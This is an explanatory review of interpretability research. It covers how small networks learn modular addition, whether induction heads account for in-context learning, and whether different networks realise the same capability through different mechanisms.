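*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why each neuron ends up with a single frequency. Each neuron has input weights for the numbers and output weights for the answers, and both sets start as random mixtures of waves of every frequency. A frequency grows faster if it is already strong in both sets and its waves in the two sets are well aligned. Small advantages compound, so one frequency comes to dominate the neuron. The random starting weights therefore largely determine which frequency dominates, which would explain why networks trained from different seeds use different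 frequencies.

He and colleagues describe the weights in terms of waves from the start. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, try to derive the waves from the training data. If the first number is 3, the answer is always the second number shifted three places around the circle, and other first numbers give other shifts. A wave is the only kind of pattern that keeps its shape under every such shift and changes only its phase, the position of its peaks. As a result, each frequency grows almost independently of the others early in training.

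For one frequency in one neuron, let *u*, *v* and *w* be the strengths of its waves in the weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. If the waves are aligned, then roughly

growth of *u* = *C* × *v* × *w* − decay strength × *u*

and similarly for *v* and *w*, where *C* is a constant. Suppose that *C* is 1, the decay strength is 0.1 and the three waves are equally strong. At a strength of 0.12 they grow, because 0.12 × 0.12 is more than 0.1 × 0.12. At 0.08 they shrink. Weight decay therefore sets a threshold, and only frequencies that start above it survive.

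In Wang and colleagues' experiments, most neurons faded and the few that grew were dominated by one frequency. The method also predicted which patterns would appear in a network that learned XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. The XOR prediction matters because researchers had known about the waves in modular addition for years, and it is easier to construct a theory that only reproduces a known result.

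The two papers explain why training favours waves and how the seed determines which ones the network learns, but mainly for small starting weights and early training. In their mathematical analysis, He and colleagues also replace the usual activation function, which determines a neuron's output, with squaring. In their grokking experiment, the weight norm was still rising when the network began to generalise, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' transformer it was falling, so the stages of training evidently differ between the two kinds of network.

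### From possible to actual explanations

A how-possibly explanation describes a way something could come about, while a how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that produced it. James Watson's proposal about holes in RNA was a how-possibly explanation that turned out to be wrong.

Nanda and colleagues give a how-actually explanation of how their finished transformer adds, since they read the algorithm from its weights and tested it by ablation. The explanation of why it learned to add is nearly as well supported, because researchers have tested how weight decay, training-set size and output scale affect transformers of the same design. They can explain much less about why a particular run succeeds at step 10,000 rather than 8,000, because nobody has shown how to calculate that step from the seed.

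The account of why the transformer uses those five frequencies is still a how-possibly explanation, because the theory was worked out for networks without attention. A direct test would be to predict the frequencies from the transformer's starting weights, then strengthen a different frequency before training and see whether the trained network uses it.

How-possibly explanations can still change what we should believe. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) gives the example of Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Counters of two kinds move around a grid until perhaps a third of each counter's neighbours are of its own kind, and this mild preference is enough to separate the two kinds. The model refutes the claim that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it doesn't show why any real city is segregated.

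The modular addition results similarly refute two claims about neural networks: that a sudden jump in performance requires an equally sudden change inside the network, and that a network has stopped learning once its training score is perfect. Anyone who relies on either claim about a large model now needs evidence from that model. But the results don't show that large models do arithmetic with angles, or that their sudden improvements come from removing memorised answers.

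Language models may well learn differently from the small network, which saw the same 3,800 sums thousands of times. A language model sees much of its training text only a few times. When Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on five-digit addition with new sums at every step, it learned suddenly but did not grok, because it never had a fixed set to memorise. Varma and colleagues say their explanation depends on a clean division between fast, inefficient circuits and slow, efficient ones, whereas they expect a realistic model to have many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies.

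*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* says that small cases researchers can solve mathematically are a valuable source of intuition about larger networks. It also predicts that a theory that fits realistic networks will fail in many small or handcrafted cases. A correct theory of how networks learn modular addition might therefore differ from the one needed to explain large models.

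## Do induction heads explain how models came to learn from context?

Given the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", many language models answer "Cairo" without being told to name capitals. This is called in-context learning. The model uses material in its prompt to do better on what follows, with no change to its weights. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed that most in-context learning comes from induction heads, a kind of attention head that forms suddenly, early in training. Several teams have since tested this by interfering with the training of language models and toy networks.

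### The two-head circuit

An induction head completes a pattern that has occurred before. If token A came just before token B earlier in the text, and A now appears again, the head raises the logit of B. To do this it has to attend to B, but B's embedding contains nothing about A. Another head, in an earlier layer, supplies that information:

1. At every position, a previous-token head copies information about the preceding token into the stream. The stream at B now also contains "A came before this".
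2. At the second A, the induction head compares the current token with these records and attends to the position where they match, which is B's.
3. The induction head copies B to the current position, which raises B's logit.

The rule applies to any two tokens, even if they never occurred together in the training text. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form the circuit, because the induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

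The simplest induction head, which matches only the last token, would not solve the prompt about Ana and Ben, because both "Oslo" and "Rome" follow "in". An induction head that matched a longer stretch of text could solve it.

### The original case

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified induction heads by running models on a repeated sequence of random tokens. To count as an induction head, a head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

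They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. Later papers call this the token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

Olsson and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign. The measure covers every kind of help that earlier text provides, from a repeated surname to the topic. Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several worked examples of a task and the model has to complete a new one.

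In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference was below 0.15 at first. It rose abruptly to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50. Induction heads formed while the difference was rising.

Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments that induction heads provide most in-context learning, and rated the strength of each:

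| Argument | Evidence | Their rating for large models |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in dozens of models | Medium, correlational |
| Changed architecture | In-context learning appears earlier if the circuit is easier to form | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduces the token-loss difference | None, because they did not ablate heads in large models |
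| Examples | Some heads that copy random tokens also translate or match abstract patterns | Makes the claim plausible |
| Known mechanism | The circuit in small models could also work with looser matches | Medium for some in-context learning, none for most of it |
| Continuity | Small and large models go through similar changes | Analogy |

Overall, they rated the evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues cite the same ablations and also limit the causal claim to attention-only models.

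In the architecture experiment, Olsson and colleagues changed the keys, the lists of numbers that a head uses to decide where to attend. They blended each token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key = *s* × token's own key + (1 − *s*) × previous token's key

Each head learns its own value of *s*, between 0 and 1, during training. This change lets a single head do what otherwise requires two heads. With it, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

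This result weakens a rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues raised. They suggested that the sudden change might happen when a model learns to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible at once. The result counts against this because a one-layer model cannot combine heads across layers. But blended keys could also help other mechanisms that use the preceding token.

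The examples of looser matching came from a model with 13 billion parameters. In one test, each line of the prompt named a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a number that stood for that combination. One head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. It counted as an induction head because it also copied random tokens. An induction head can therefore contribute to something like few-shot learning, but a few selected heads are weak evidence of how much few-shot learning depends on induction heads.

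### How the heads form

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used clamping, which means fixing chosen activations throughout training, to study how induction heads form. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences that each showed two labeled handwritten characters, then one of the characters again without its label. They reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, so a network could find the right label only in the prompt.

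Accuracy stalled at about 50% because the network had learned only to pick one of the two labels in its context. It then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed. By clamping different activations, the team identified three subcircuits. Each develops smoothly, but their interaction may produce the jump. One copies the label to the output, a step that earlier researchers had often assumed was easy. The two-number example is similar in form, since neither number grows much until the other is large enough.

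All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest one from the finished network reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the others made up for it. When the team trained networks with only one second-layer head active, each learned the task, but later than the full network. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but were not necessary for it.

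This is good causal evidence about how induction heads form, but it comes from a task that requires only matching and copying, so it cannot show how much a language model's in-context learning depends on those heads.

### In-context learning can fade

In the clamping experiment, the random labels forced the network to use its prompt. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, gave each type of character a permanent label instead. A network could then answer by finding a matching example in the prompt or by recalling a label stored in its weights. The team distinguished these strategies by testing the network on prompts with reassigned labels and on prompts with no matching example.

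The networks first learned to use the prompt, then gradually lost this ability and relied on memorised labels instead, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier researchers had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. The change is roughly the reverse of grokking, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

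*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) explains the rise and fall of in-context learning with a small mathematical model in which two strategies both compete and help each other. In-context learning develops faster, but training eventually favours the other strategy, which relies partly on the weights. When the researchers made the example in the prompt identical to the one in the question, training no longer favoured the other strategy, and in-context learning persisted.

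Explaining how a model acquired in-context learning may therefore also require explaining why the model kept it. Language models may be less likely to lose it, since ordinary text is full of names and phrases that no model could have memorised in advance. But the result shows that in-context learning can disappear even when it would still solve every training example.

### Function-vector heads

Few-shot learning may depend more on function-vector heads than on induction heads. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as naming capital cities. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples, so that it no longer demonstrates the task, and insert the average output. If this makes the right answer more probable, the head scores highly.

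Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed 1% to 20% of each model's heads, starting with those that had the highest induction or function-vector scores. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models.

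Many of the strongest function-vector heads also had high induction scores. To separate their effects, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still reduced it a lot.

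The token-loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore arises because two different measures are both called "in-context learning".

The experiment may understate the role of induction because it leaves in place heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads. If such a head helps with few-shot tasks partly by copying, the experiment doesn't count that contribution toward induction. But this omission cannot explain why function-vector heads matter even when the strongest induction heads remain.

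Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the strongest function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, but no heads made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads were strong, which fits that suggestion. But both observations concern timing, so they cannot show that function-vector heads would have failed to form without induction heads.

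### Adding text to copy

If a shortage of induction heads limits few-shot learning, training that produces more of them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with a method called Bi-Induct on models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They added snippets to the training data, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The chance of adding a snippet before each piece of ordinary text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training. They compared these models with models trained with the same amount of computation on ordinary text alone.

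At the two smaller sizes, the snippets led to induction heads in earlier layers and slightly more of them, but few-shot performance barely changed. At 1 billion parameters, the average score on 14 standard benchmarks was 24.2 with ordinary training and 24.3 with the best mixture of snippets. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word, the 1-billion-parameter model with ordinary training did best.

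The abstract says that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction activity, but the results at 1 billion parameters contradict this. The ordinary model had 12 heads with a positive induction score, compared with 6 in the best Bi-Induct model. The ordinary model's better few-shot performance therefore does not count against induction heads. The evidence that more induction brings no benefit comes from the two smaller model sizes.

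Even there, a side effect of the snippets could have hidden a benefit. The snippets replaced ordinary text, and the resulting models predicted ordinary text less well. When the snippets repeated tokens in the same order, the smallest model's perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the average loss) rose from 21.8 to 25.8.

Sabry and Belz also removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and measured the change in the score on the simpler tasks:

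| 1-billion-parameter model | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| Training with repeated snippets | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The ordinary model depended more on its strongest induction heads, at the smaller sizes too. Sabry and Belz conclude that a training method can strengthen a mechanism without making the model depend on it. The size of these drops does not show how much few-shot learning depends on induction itself, because some of the removed heads may also have been function-vector heads.

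Another version of the snippets repeated the tokens in reverse order. Training on this version produced almost no heads that copy backwards, so giving a model many examples of a pattern does not guarantee that it will develop a head for that pattern.

### Taking away the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) made the opposite change in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained Hapax, a model with 1 billion parameters, and left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already occurred as a pair in the same context. This masked 31.7% of the training tokens.

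By the end of training, Hapax was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% for prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. For a control model, the team masked the same number of tokens at random. At step 5,000, the control's copying accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for Hapax. The loss of copying therefore came from which tokens the team masked, not how many.

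The team then tested few-shot learning on 34 abstractive tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer and not extract it from the prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may still appear in a worked example by chance. The team therefore ran a second test that excluded such examples:

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary model | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
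| Right answer may appear in an example | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Right answer never appears in an example | 15.1% | 22.1% |

In the second test, the two models also began to improve at about the same time. This is good evidence that abstractive few-shot learning does not require the sudden formation of many induction heads. If it did, Hapax should have learned these tasks much later or not at all.

Hapax could have scored higher in the second test without being better at few-shot learning. When a token recurs during training, the loss counts what comes next only if it has not followed that token before, so Hapax can learn to expect something new. Six of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the logit of the token that an induction head would copy. In the second test, every answer in the examples is wrong for the new question, so a model that avoids repeating those answers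 has an advantage even if it understands the task no better.

The averages also obscure a large loss on three tasks about whole sentences. Accuracy on these tasks fell from 39.2% to 9.4% in the first test, though it rose from 4.7% to 18.1% in the second. The ordinary model had evidently relied heavily on answers it could copy.

Hapax does not show that few-shot learning can arise without any induction heads, because some copying remained. A stricter version that also masked similar tokens reduced copying by 89% and still learned many of the tasks, though it did worse than the ordinary model in the first test. The main results come from one seed, but two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

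### Removing the text that builds the heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) appear to contradict this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They estimated how much each training example contributed to an induction head's prefix-matching score in small Pythia models. They then retrained the models through the period when the heads form, either deleting or repeating the most influential examples (at most 10% of the total).

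Deleting these examples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or repeating random examples had no such effect. The influential examples were often highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX or strings like "AczgAczgAczg". Influential examples from earlier or later stages of training worked too, so the effect didn't depend on examples from one particular stage. Induction heads kept developing even when the team masked 95% of the examples in a short period.

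In-context learning changed along with the heads. Chen, Luo and Pan call this direct causal evidence that the two are linked, whereas Şahin and colleagues conclude that the link is weaker than people had thought. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Hapax | Mechanistic data attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1 and 2.8 billion parameters | 14 to 160 million parameters |
| Intervention | Masks copyable tokens throughout training | Deletes or repeats influential examples for a limited period |
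| Induction heads | Fewer and weaker, even at the end | Form earlier or later, but reach similar final strength |
| Token-loss difference | Gets worse during training | Rises and falls with the heads |
| Abstractive few-shot accuracy | Starts to rise at a similar time and ends at a similar level | Not measured |

The results agree that models with weaker induction heads benefit less from a longer context, as measured by the token-loss difference. They conflict only if we treat that difference as a measure of few-shot learning, which Chen, Luo and Pan did not test.

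Their intervention also mainly changed when the heads formed, since the heads reached similar strength in the end. The deleted examples therefore help explain the timing, but not why the heads formed at all. Wang and Murfet's reweighting of tokens, by contrast, could prevent the induction circuit from forming.

Neither experiment changed induction heads alone. Repetitive text could also teach a model to use repetition through other components, so deleting it might reduce the token-loss difference without affecting induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan accept that hidden causes of this kind remain possible. Hapax's masking made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 3.76 at step 5,000, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the randomly masked one. Such general damage could explain a failure to learn few-shot tasks, but it makes Hapax's success at them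 more convincing.

Deleting the influential examples might delay few-shot learning in a small model but not in a large one, because induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Researchers could check this by repeating the deletion experiment on a larger model and testing it on abstractive tasks at every checkpoint.

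### The heads change during training

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads through the training of three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses only 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for any one token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the token it should copy was at least 50 times a baseline level. To see whether the heads that form early stay in place, Xu compared those at the first checkpoint where any passed this threshold with those at the end of training.

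By the measure that Méloux and colleagues used for circuits, the overlap was 0.33 in both Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. Two groups of four heads that share two would have an overlap of 0.33. In OLMo, no heads dropped out, and the overlap was low only because other heads joined later. In the other two models, some of the strongest early heads stopped behaving like induction heads. Two in OLMoE fell from about 160 times the baseline to 3 times or less.

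These groups contain only a few heads, so one head can change the overlap considerably. Each model also comes from a single training run. But the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu used other thresholds, so the turnover does not depend on setting the threshold at 50.

The heads that dropped out in Pythia came to attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever it was, and removing them from the finished model no longer harmed copying. One of the heads that dropped out in OLMoE became a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token, like the heads in the circuit for indirect objects. Removing it still reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, though accuracy was only about 4% to 5% to begin with. Xu argues that finding the earlier occurrence is itself a step in induction, so this head had changed its role within the mechanism.

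Real models therefore have heads like the invented head D, which did the copying at step 5,000 and was irrelevant by step 10,000. An attention-based test can also exclude a head that the mechanism still depends on, as happened with OLMoE's duplicate-token head.

### Models that rely more on induction heads

How much a model depends on induction heads also varies with its architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models based on the same 3-billion-parameter design and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. Another started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them. The third was a looped model, which applies one block of eight layers twice.

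The grown and looped models gained more from a long context than the ordinary model did. In the grown model, the 12 strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of the 12 came from two of those four. Duplicating layers had spread these early heads through the network.

Kapl and colleagues used Yin and Steinhardt's method to remove induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. When they removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance and the token-loss difference fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The limited role Yin and Steinhardt found for induction heads is therefore not a fixed property of language models. Function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot learning in all three models.

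They also repeated the experiment in which networks can either use the prompt or memorise labels. The grown and looped networks retained more in-context learning than an ordinary network of the same depth, but were worse at answering from memory. But growing and looping change much more than the induction heads, so the comparison does not show that relying on those heads caused the networks to retain more in-context learning.

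### Which version of the claim survives?

The evidence still supports the claim about copying. Ablation shows that small models need induction heads to continue repeated sequences, and the clamping experiments show in detail how such heads can form. In the language models studied in Hapax and the deletion experiment, induction heads changed along with copying or its benefits. The sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues observed was largely the models learning to copy.

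The evidence supports a weaker claim about the token-loss difference, that induction heads contribute to it in large models as well as small ones. Nobody has shown that they account for most of it in large models. Şahin and colleagues found that the difference improves suddenly in ordinary training only because so many tokens in ordinary text repeat. When they calculated it from tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared, and Hapax did as well as the ordinary model. Earlier text must therefore help models in ways that exact copying does not explain.

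The evidence contradicts the claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning in general. Function-vector heads matter more in most of the models compared so far, and Hapax learned abstractive tasks on a normal schedule with few induction heads. Hapax also formed function-vector heads and relied on them for few-shot learning. This counts against the idea that models need the usual burst of induction heads before they can develop function-vector heads, but a small amount of induction might still be enough. To test that, researchers would have to prevent prefix matching completely throughout training, without also teaching the model to avoid repetition, and see whether function-vector heads still form.

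## What is explained if models do the same thing differently?

Hapax learned many few-shot tasks about as well as an ordinary model, although it had far fewer induction heads. If models can do the same thing by different means, an explanation of how one model does it may reveal little about how another does it. Philosophers call a capability multiply realizable if relevantly different mechanisms can produce it. They have argued since the 1960s about how common multiple realizability is and what it would mean for explanation.

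### Octopuses, money and corkscrews

Hilary Putnam raised the issue in 1967, in a paper now known as *The Nature of Mental States*, while arguing against the theory that pain is a particular physical state of the brain. If it were, every creature that can feel pain would have to share that state, and an octopus's brain is very unlike a human's. Putnam thought pain was more likely a functional state, defined by its role between what a creature senses and what it does. Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the argument to other fields. Economists have a law that bad money drives out good, and the money could be coins, banknotes or shells. No useful physical description covers everything that counts as money, so Fodor concluded that physics could not replace the economists' law.

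Jaegwon Kim replied with a dilemma in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so if geologists have tested only jadeite, their results are no guide to nephrite. If human pain and octopus pain differ that much, there can be no general science of pain, only a separate one for each kind of creature. If findings about one do apply to the other, the underlying states must have something in common, and it is doubtful that they differ in any relevant way.

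William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), objected that philosophers had compared brains in finer detail than minds. People say that a human and an octopus are both hungry, ignoring how differently the two look for food, but count every difference between their brains. Neuroscientists use a more even standard. They identify corresponding areas in the brains of different species and learn about human brains by studying monkeys.

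In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro asked which differences should count. Two corkscrews of the same design, one steel and one aluminium, pull out corks in the same way, so the difference in metal is irrelevant. A corkscrew with two levers differs relevantly from one with a plain handle because it gets the cork out in a different way.

The same test works for networks. Suppose the labelling head is the third head in its layer in one seed's model and the seventh in another's. A transformer adds up the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so swapping the third and seventh heads would not change the result. The two models differ only in which head does the labelling. Suppose a third model has no labels. It numbers the residents and the cities in order of appearance, and matches the first resident to the first city. If a prompt begins "Ana knows Ben.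 Ben lives in Rome. Ana lives in Oslo", this model will wrongly place Ana in Rome, while the models with labels will get it right. This difference matters to the explanation because it predicts different mistakes.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition seemed to be a clear case of two algorithms for one task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose heads always attended equally to every position. Both learned to add modulo 59, and both represented the numbers as points on circles. The ordinary transformer seemed to use the Clock, the trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, while the one with constant attention seemed to use a new algorithm, the Pizza.

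The Clock adds two angles, whereas the Pizza takes the midpoint between two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is at 30° and 2 is at 60°, so their midpoint is at 45°. Doubling that gives 90°, which is 3 o'clock. For 10 and 5, at 300° and 150°, the midpoint is at 225°, and doubling gives 450°, which is again 3 o'clock. The drawback is that the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers get further apart, and its direction becomes harder to read. For a possible answer *c*, the two algorithms give these scores:

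Clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*) ÷ 2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock score of the right answer | Pizza score of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 | 1 | 0 |

When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network's accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because each circle is weak on different pairs of numbers. The ordinary transformer got every sum right with three circles.

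The researchers then blended constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with more ordinary attention tended towards the Clock, and wider networks needed more of it before they switched to that algorithm. Many networks used neither algorithm. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers left the others mostly unanalysed.

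Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction. They examined two of the original networks, one of each supposed type. In both, the inputs to the MLP neurons formed a flat disc, the shape that comes from adding the two points as the Pizza does, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation. They also trained 703 networks of each type, and the neurons of the two types responded most strongly to very similar pairs of numbers. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

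This is strong evidence that the two types of network begin the calculation in the same way. It would revise the multiplication step in Nanda and colleagues' account, but not the angles or the use of several frequencies. The original pair of networks still differed in their outputs, so they aren't identical. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the right answer's score was of the gap between the two numbers. The result was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

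McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, look for a common algorithm at a more abstract level, modeled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, since no other number in that range leaves both remainders. A network's frequencies constrain the answer more loosely. Each frequency narrows it down to a set of numbers that score well, and only the right answer scores well on all of them. The team compares this to a search procedure that two programmers write in different ways.

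Any two networks that give the same answers are alike at some level of abstraction, even if only because both "add modulo 59". An abstract account explains something only if it predicts more than correct answers. McCracken and colleagues predicted that a network would need a number of frequencies roughly proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, and this held for Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. When the modulus was 66, networks were also more likely to learn frequencies that divide it exactly, as the theorem would require. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception. They learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, and nobody knows why adding a layer or an embedding reduces this to a handful.

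Whether Clock and Pizza networks do the same thing therefore depends on what we want to explain. The abstract account explains why a few frequencies are enough. To predict which sums a network will answer with the lowest confidence, we need to know how strongly its scores depend on the gap between the two numbers being added.

### Two readings of the same networks

Researchers can also disagree about a mechanism when the networks are the same. In mathematics, a group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members, where the set and rule meet certain conditions. The numbers on a clock form a group, and so do the 120 ways to shuffle five items, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

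Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine the elements of various groups and proposed that they all use the same algorithm. In their account, the network represents each element as a matrix, a grid of numbers that describes how to rotate or reflect points in space. Multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination.

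Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with shuffles of five and six items and reached a different conclusion. Before its activation function, almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, determined by each input's class of shuffles, or coset. One class contains all the shuffles that put item 5 first. A neuron might add a number for the first shuffle's class to a number for the second's, and the two cancel out exactly when the combined shuffle puts item 5 first. Twenty-five facts like this, one for each item and place, are enough to identify any shuffle of five items.

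In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that connects the two accounts. One example is a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Every shuffle of its four corners corresponds to a rotation or reflection that maps the tetrahedron onto itself. A matrix describes that movement, and sorting the shuffles by where they send one particular corner gives cosets. The team found such shapes in the networks' weights. For shuffles of five items, the shape has five corners in four-dimensional space.

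To test their account, they wrote a program that used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. If the explanation is accurate, the program can take shortcuts instead of trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The program ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and it proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the remaining 55%, we can't tell from this result whether the networks work differently or the proof was too loose.

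The original disagreement is therefore poor evidence of multiple realizability. Much of it was between two partial descriptions of one mechanism.

### Consistency across seeds and sizes

Language models are harder to compare because nobody knows their full algorithms. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five ways in which circuits in two models might be the same:

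| Kind of match | What the two circuits have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Their parts do the same job |
| Developmental | They form at similar points in training |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar depth |
| Relational | Their parts connect to other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | They occupy similar regions in the space of weights |

Trott regards a functional match as the minimum. To see how other kinds of match vary, he tracked heads that attend to the preceding token in four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine seeds for each. These heads appeared at about step 1,000 in all four sizes, slightly earlier in the larger models. The strongest head developed similarly over training across seeds of the same size, with an average correlation of 0.99. The heads' location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they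 tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so the study doesn't show that they did the same job.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined whole circuits in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The abilities studied, and the types of head that support them, appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes dropped out and others replaced them, but the overall algorithm stayed the same, so only the parts carrying it out had changed.

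A larger study found more variation between individual heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 types of transformer, with 50 seeds each for the smaller ones and five for those the size of GPT-2 small. They matched each head in one model to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another, then averaged the similarity over all the other seeds. In one eight-layer design, the average was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and in deeper layers the unstable heads tended to be the more important ones. Weight decay made heads considerably more stable.

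The unstable heads may still take part in the same algorithm. An attention pattern shows which tokens a head attends to, but not what it copies from them. Two models might also divide one job differently among several heads, so that no head in one has a close match in the other. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream varied much less between seeds than the heads did, which fits this possibility. Bechtel and Mundale's advice would then be to compare what information the models pass on, rather than which heads pass it on.

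In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted how many heads carry the answer in the indirect-object task. Using pairs of prompts that differed only in the repeated name, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with the same heads' outputs from the other prompt. The replacement succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. They defined a model's circuit size as the size of the smallest set of heads that succeeded more than 90% of the time. The circuit size was three for OpenAI's GPT-2 small and two for each of five other models with the same architecture. All six models chose the right name on at least 98.9% of prompts.

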